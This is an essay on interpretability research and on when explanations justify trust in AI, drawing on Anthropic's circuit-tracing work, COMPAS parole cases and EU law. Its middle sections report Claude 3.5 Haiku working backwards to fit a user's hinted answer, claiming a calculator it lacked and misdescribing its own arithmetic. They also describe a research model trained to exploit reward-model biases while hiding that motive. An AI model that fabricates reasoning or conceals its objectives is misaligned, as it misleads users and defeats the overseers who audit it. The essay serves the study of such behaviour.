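As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Because single neurons are hard to label, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the internal features. Training minimises

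Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here y is the output of one layer's neurons in the original model, ŷ is the imitation's version of it, and the sum covers all layers. The number λ sets how strongly training discourages using many features at once. The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

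To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text that activate it. If most of them mention Texas, the researcher labels the feature "Texas".

The next step is to trace which features contribute to the output. In the small loan network described earlier, the two hidden units contribute 9 and 12 points to applicant (1,0,1)'s score of 21. Ameisen and colleagues calculate contributions between features in much the same way and draw them as a graph, adding "error nodes" for what the imitation fails to reproduce. A program then removes the least important nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the original nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Even then, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand.

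The graph describes the imitation, which may not work the same way as the original model. In the last step, researchers therefore suppress a group of features in the original model, or replace it with another group, and record what the model writes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection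 from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and a memorised association.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit to the loan network:

h3 = max(0, x3)

The unit is active exactly when the applicant has savings, but its weight in the score is 0. Setting the unit to zero would therefore change no decision, whereas setting h1 to zero for applicant (1,0,1) would lower her score from 21 to 12 and turn the approval into a refusal. The unit is active for three of the four approved applicants and only one of the four refused applicants, so an analyst who recorded only its activity and the network's decisions might wrongly conclude that the network uses it to approve people.

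An intervention can also count against an explanation. If the model had still answered "Austin" after the swap to California, we would have had strong reason to doubt that it reached the answer through Texas.

The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers run the test. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results. But they typically try an intervention over several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. Some changes in other features also follow automatically from the way they intervene, so they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that the features still come from the imitation, so the test is only partly independent of it.

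### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. In the graph, it estimated the size of the sum and worked out the last digit in parallel. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, which in turn activated features for sums ending in 5. 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

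Interventions mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the estimate of size hardly changed, but the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 instead should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

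A test on a different task is more convincing. The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

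Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for the same conversation contained the size estimate and the table entry instead. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

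The model wrote this account after answering, so the account cannot have helped produce the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, those steps might have become part of the computation.

### A derivation written backwards

In a second case, the model did write its reasoning before the answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. In the prompt, the user also said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4.

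The model's written reasoning gives the cosine as 0.8, then multiplies it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by working backward, dividing the 4 in the hint by the 5 it would multiply by next. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. They made the same change to a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. In that case, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, although it sometimes expressed doubts along the way.

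Someone with no access to the network could have discovered the hint's influence by changing the hint. Tracing also identified the false step, in which the model presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation although it had chosen the number to fit the answer. But the graph did not show why the model used the hint. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, so the case is weak evidence of how well an auditor with no such suspicion would do.

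When nobody suggested an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model was probably guessing. They could not rule out a computation that their tools had missed, such as one that favours values near 1 and −1 because cosines are often close to them.

### A stated reason that passed the test

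The same kind of check can support a stated reason. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model named visual disturbances. Its stated reason was that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

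The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Features for those disorders had also been active, more weakly, as an alternative diagnosis. This result supports the model's claim that preeclampsia was a reason for its original suggestion.

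Other cases were less clear than this textbook one. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model recommended asking about chest pain and wrote that the answer would significantly change how doctors investigated. Chest pain does help distinguish the two conditions, heart failure and blocked blood flow to the heart. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each condition.

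### A model with a hidden objective

It is harder to find a reason that a model has learned to conceal. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, which scores their responses. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases that reward models supposedly have. Its training data included descriptions of a fictional study that listed these biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it hid its motive when asked.

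The model also began to act on biases it had only read about. For example, it often ended a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, although nobody had trained it to. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this aim inside the model. They found a feature that was active in texts about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they removed the conversation format from the same text. This pattern is only a correlation, so they suppressed the feature and several related ones.

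| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Following a poem with a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 if they witness a crime | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The figures for the law school question come from 50 sampled responses each, but the changes are too large to be random variation.

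The hidden aim did not fully explain every habit. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient in a soup, a bias it had been directly trained to show. The strongest routes to this answer ran through ordinary cooking features and bypassed the features for reward model biases. But suppressing those bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so both routes seem to have mattered.

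Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective in advance, so they could search for features related to it. Someone auditing an ordinary commercial model would have no description of its objective to start from.

### Putting internal states into words

Tracing takes a lot of human work for each prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that automatically describes a model's activations in English.

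A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it in four or five short fragments. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. The usual score is

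1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the mean of all the activations in the test. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the mean scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Each covers a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The two copies could in principle score well by using a private code instead of readable English. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Anthropic, whose researchers developed the method, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

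The descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat some English-speaking users as if they were Russian, although nothing in the prompts suggested it. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

The researchers also tried the method on the model with the hidden objective. An automated auditor that could read the descriptions identified the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. Auditors with earlier tools had succeeded only when they could search that data. The result is encouraging, but the objective had been planted, so the researchers could check the auditor's conclusion against a known answer.

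### Does rebuilding a state explain it?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In its example, the first part of a description notes that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording moved the rebuilt activation further from the original.

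An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives some support to this objection. They removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, so the score depends partly on accuracy. But removing a false claim did more damage if it was related to the text than if it was unrelated, which suggests that a claim can also improve the score by being close to the truth. The rate of invented details stayed roughly constant during training. The experiment did not test claims about the model's purposes, the ones an auditor would most want to rely on.

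The method's developers don't treat a high score as proof. They advise users to look for recurring themes, treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans the last word of a line of rhyming verse before it starts writing the line. In one couplet, the autoencoder's description of the model's state at the preceding line break mentioned "rabbit". To test this description, the developers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two to alter the model's state. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time.

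This is an intervention, so it provides evidence that the reconstruction score cannot, but it may still leave the meaning of a state unclear. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded", and the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence of what the model believed before it chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that the altered state might instead have acted like an instruction added to the prompt.

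The same difficulty affects claims that a model knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that indicated this awareness even when the model never mentioned it, and these indications changed as expected when they made the prompts more realistic. But a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would probably change in the same way. For a commercial model, there is no independent record of what it "believed" to show which interpretation is right.

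### What the tools leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even those examples cover only a small part of what the model did.

Part of the gap comes from the imitation. In one test, a user asked for a program to search for passwords but scrambled the spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The imitation may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more over the following layers.

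The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A graph also normally leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain what the model does. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku tends by default to activate features for being unable to answer a question. Familiar names suppress these features, which helps explain why the model answers. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from.

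The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had looked only at examples of text when they concluded that the table entry for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and they tested them all. Nobody can list every situation in which a model might refuse a request or flatter a user, so a mistaken label for one of those features would be much harder to notice. A single concept may also be spread over many features. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature active for all of them.

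Because of these gaps, a factor missing from a graph may still have influenced the answer. Suppose a language model advises against a loan, and the graph for its answer contains no feature for the applicant's gender. Gender may have played no part. Or it may have affected which words in the application the model used, kept some other feature inactive, or acted through the part of the computation that the imitation did not reproduce.

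## Do people need a system's reasons in order to trust it?

People rely on many things without knowing how they work, such as medicines and autopilots, and few people who rely on a model will ever trace its internal steps. Trusting a system means being willing to rely on it, wisely or not. *Warranted trust* means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 loan files and is right about 80 of them. A loan officer accepts 75 of the 80 right answers and 9 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so the officer gets 75 + 11 = 86 files right, more than the model alone. The vendor then adds explanations, and the officer accepts 79 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. The officer now trusts the model more, following it on 92 files instead of 84, but still gets 79 + 7 = 86 right.

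### Readable models and large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can read it. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. All the groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

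In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They reported slightly more confidence in it than participants who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

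The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. Participants who could see that weight had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but they corrected the price less than participants who were shown the model as a black box.

The second experiment used lower prices, closer to the US median, and gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but essentially vanished for participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. An office that uses a readable model could adopt both remedies with little effort, by asking staff for their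 own judgement first and flagging unusual cases.

These participants were members of the public who used one model for a few minutes. Someone who studies a model before anyone uses it may get more from reading it. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the unusual apartments after seeing from the model's weights how much it would overvalue an extra bathroom.

### Explanations and wrong advice

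Earlier studies had found that people decide more accurately when a model explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. In such a study, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with the model will raise their score, though the model alone would still score higher.

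Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. For the admission test, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the model's answer.

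On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the model got 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer got 88%, which is not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong.

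One exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. The model made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

The researchers also showed people arguments for two answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain advice, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. They may have doubted the advice without being able to tell which answer was right.

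A person wrote the explanations for the admission test as plausible arguments for whatever the model had chosen, without consulting its computation, so they cannot have been faithful. The result for that task is therefore evidence about how convincing text affects people. It doesn't show whether people would do better with an accurate account of the model's reasons.

### When explanations make checking easier

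Across 90 studies, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. This doesn't show that the trust was warranted. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who trusted the system more were more likely to change their answer on its advice, whether that corrected a mistake or introduced one. Their trust therefore had no significant correlation with their accuracy when they had initially disagreed with the system. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* describes a broader review, which found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI systems performed together.

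Language models often explain their answers even when no one asks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affected reliance among 308 participants who answered factual questions. Participants relied more on a response when it included supporting details, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

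*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a more reassuring result from a fact-checking experiment. Highlighted words, written explanations and chains of thought did not make people rely more on wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. They often used this evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

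The two experiments differ in many ways, but access to evidence probably explains part of the difference in their results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that explanations based on features increased reliance on wrong advice, while showing similar examples led to better decisions.

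A source or a marked route helps a user judge whether the answer is right, but it doesn't show why the model gave that answer. Users who can check each answer this way can have warranted trust in the system without knowing its reasons.

### The person the decision is about

A loan officer who sees many cases may learn where a model fails, but an applicant sees only one decision and did not choose to rely on the model. If she believes the model got her case wrong, a high accuracy rate does not show that she is mistaken. She needs to be able to contest the decision, which means finding an error, showing that it affected the outcome and getting someone to correct it.

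In 2016, the parole board in New York State refused to release a prisoner named Glenn Rodriguez. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler writes in an opinion article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high score from COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting rearrest. Prison staff later admitted that they had entered incorrect information about him, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020). *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that Rodriguez noticed the error only after the refusal and could not show that it had changed his score. The error might have caused the high score or made almost no difference, but the company treated the tool's weights as a trade secret. The board eventually granted him parole.

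The error in another New York prisoner's case was easier to contest. In a decision published by FindLaw, a court held that his case needed a proper review because the parole appeals unit had described two of his COMPAS ratings as high when they were medium. The court didn't need to know how COMPAS produced the ratings to see that this mistake might have affected the outcome.

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing him. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because he could check his questionnaire answers and public criminal record for mistakes. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court never addressed his inability to see how much each answer counted.

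It is not safe to rely on a vendor's description of its model. The COMPAS documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed weight. If so, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line on a graph, but Rudin and colleagues found that the line bends in data from Broward County, Florida. They estimate that each additional year of age lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 after about 50. This reconstruction relies on assumptions that only the company could confirm. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether these scores came from typing errors or from the formula.

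### What an automated credit decision must explain

In the European Union, people have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer was puzzled because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the company had not provided this information, according to the Maltese data protection regulator, the IDPC.

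In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such information must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A refused loan applicant, for example, might learn that she would have got the loan if she had had savings.

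In the EU, a company can't refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must take the claim to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. In the United States, Wexler writes, developers often withhold such details from defendants even when a court order would keep them confidential.

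The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of credit scoring in general is not enough. But a customer who receives a clear letter usually cannot tell whether it is accurate. Someone with access to the model, such as a regulator, would have to alter the customer's data and check whether the result changes in the way the letter's explanation implies.

Knowing a system's reasons does not guarantee that a person can usefully contest them. ProPublica reports that a Louisiana law bars thousands of prisoners from early release because of their scores on a tool called TIGER. The tool ignores their efforts at rehabilitation and uses factors they cannot change. A prisoner who knew how TIGER had scored him could correct a clerical error, but otherwise he could only object to the rule itself.

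### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers discovered how it works, and researchers still aren't certain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London thinks doctors can be justified in using such treatments because careful testing can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why. If hospitals insisted on explanations at the expense of accuracy, patients could be worse off.

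A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. A large trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

How far London's argument applies to a model depends on how the model was tested. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the treatment and compare them with others who don't get it. Developers often test a model only on past records, and such a test could not have exposed the pneumonia network's danger to people with asthma. A trial might have exposed it, though some patients would have been harmed. London's standard is therefore stricter than much of the testing done in machine learning. He also wants to restrict each system to the tasks it has been shown to do reliably.

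Critics reply that a trial covers only the conditions it tests. It can miss harm to small groups, for example. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients, half of them treated on the model's advice, and 1% have a condition the model handles badly. Each half contains about ten such patients. If bad advice raised the risk of death from 5% to 15% for the ten treated on the model's advice, it would cause only one extra death on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

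Conditions can also change after a trial. A model that relies on the noise of a particular scanner may fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, whereas aspirin is the same compound in every hospital. A retrained model may follow a different rule, so the old trial may no longer apply.

Knowing a mechanism helps people predict what happens outside a trial. In the 1970s, researchers found that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins and related substances. The finding explained why the same drug relieves pain, irritates the stomach and slows clotting, and it gave doctors a reason to expect trouble in patients who bleed easily. London's argument therefore seems strongest for a fixed model that does one narrow task in stable conditions, in a hospital that keeps measuring the results.

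### Other ways to get what people want

In her 2020 article *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be the goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for it often want something else, such as assurance that a decision is justified or does not discriminate. They then treat interpretability as the goal when it is only one possible way to get that assurance. For instance, a lender could check for discrimination by comparing approval rates and mistakes across groups of applicants, without anyone understanding how the model works.

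Rodriguez's case supports her argument surprisingly well. He needed to know whether the wrong entry had changed his score. The company could have corrected the entry, run COMPAS again and told him the new score without revealing the formula. A lender could use the same method to tell customers how different data would have changed their results.

However, a second run shows the effect of a change only if someone has thought to test that change. Rodriguez had to find the mistake himself among the 137 items of information that COMPAS uses. If he had known which items raised his score the most, he would have known where to look first, and he could also have argued that some of them should not count at all.

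Krishnan's argument works best when people can say in advance what they want to know and can test it from outside the system, and less well for faults nobody suspects, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

### Do people know their own reasons?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may be holding automated systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers. A judge gives reasons in ordinary terms, such as the seriousness of the offence, and nobody expects her to describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think automated decisions should come with similar explanations, which need not describe the system's internal workings. They also think critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

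The best-known evidence for this comes from a review of experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had an effect when the researchers suggested it might have.

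In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were then more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand or their mothers using it.

Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read about a situation often guessed the same influences that participants reported. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what affects people, rather than by observing the actual cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be doing something similar when it gives a textbook account of how it adds numbers.

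These experiments mostly concern quick preferences and influences that people had no reason to notice. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report more accurately on thoughts they attend to during a task, such as the steps of a long calculation. A loan officer who works through a checklist may therefore know more about her reasons than a shopper choosing between identical stockings.

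One reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that people's shared background makes their mistakes easier to predict. Doctors have similar training and everyday knowledge, so they can guess that a tired colleague might overlook a rare disease and be almost certain that she won't base a diagnosis on the noise of a scanner. Nobody who can recognise horses would call a Ferrari a horse because of a copyright tag on the image. We can therefore infer more from a person's good test score than from the same score by a model. Language models learn from human writing and may share more of this background, but a human-sounding explanation is weak evidence that a model's mistakes will resemble a person's.

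Shared background helps less when people hide their reasons or don't know them, as with the admissions officers who cited "leadership". Institutions have other protections, such as requiring officials to give written reasons that an appeal body can compare with the file. If an official cites a missed payment when refusing a loan, but the file shows none, the refusal has no basis, whatever the official was really thinking.

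There are also reasons to ask more of machines than of people in some respects. One loan officer's bad habit affects only that officer's cases, while a model can repeat the same mistake in every branch of a bank. A model is also easier to test. A regulator can run it on the same file a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas a loan officer would soon recognise the file.
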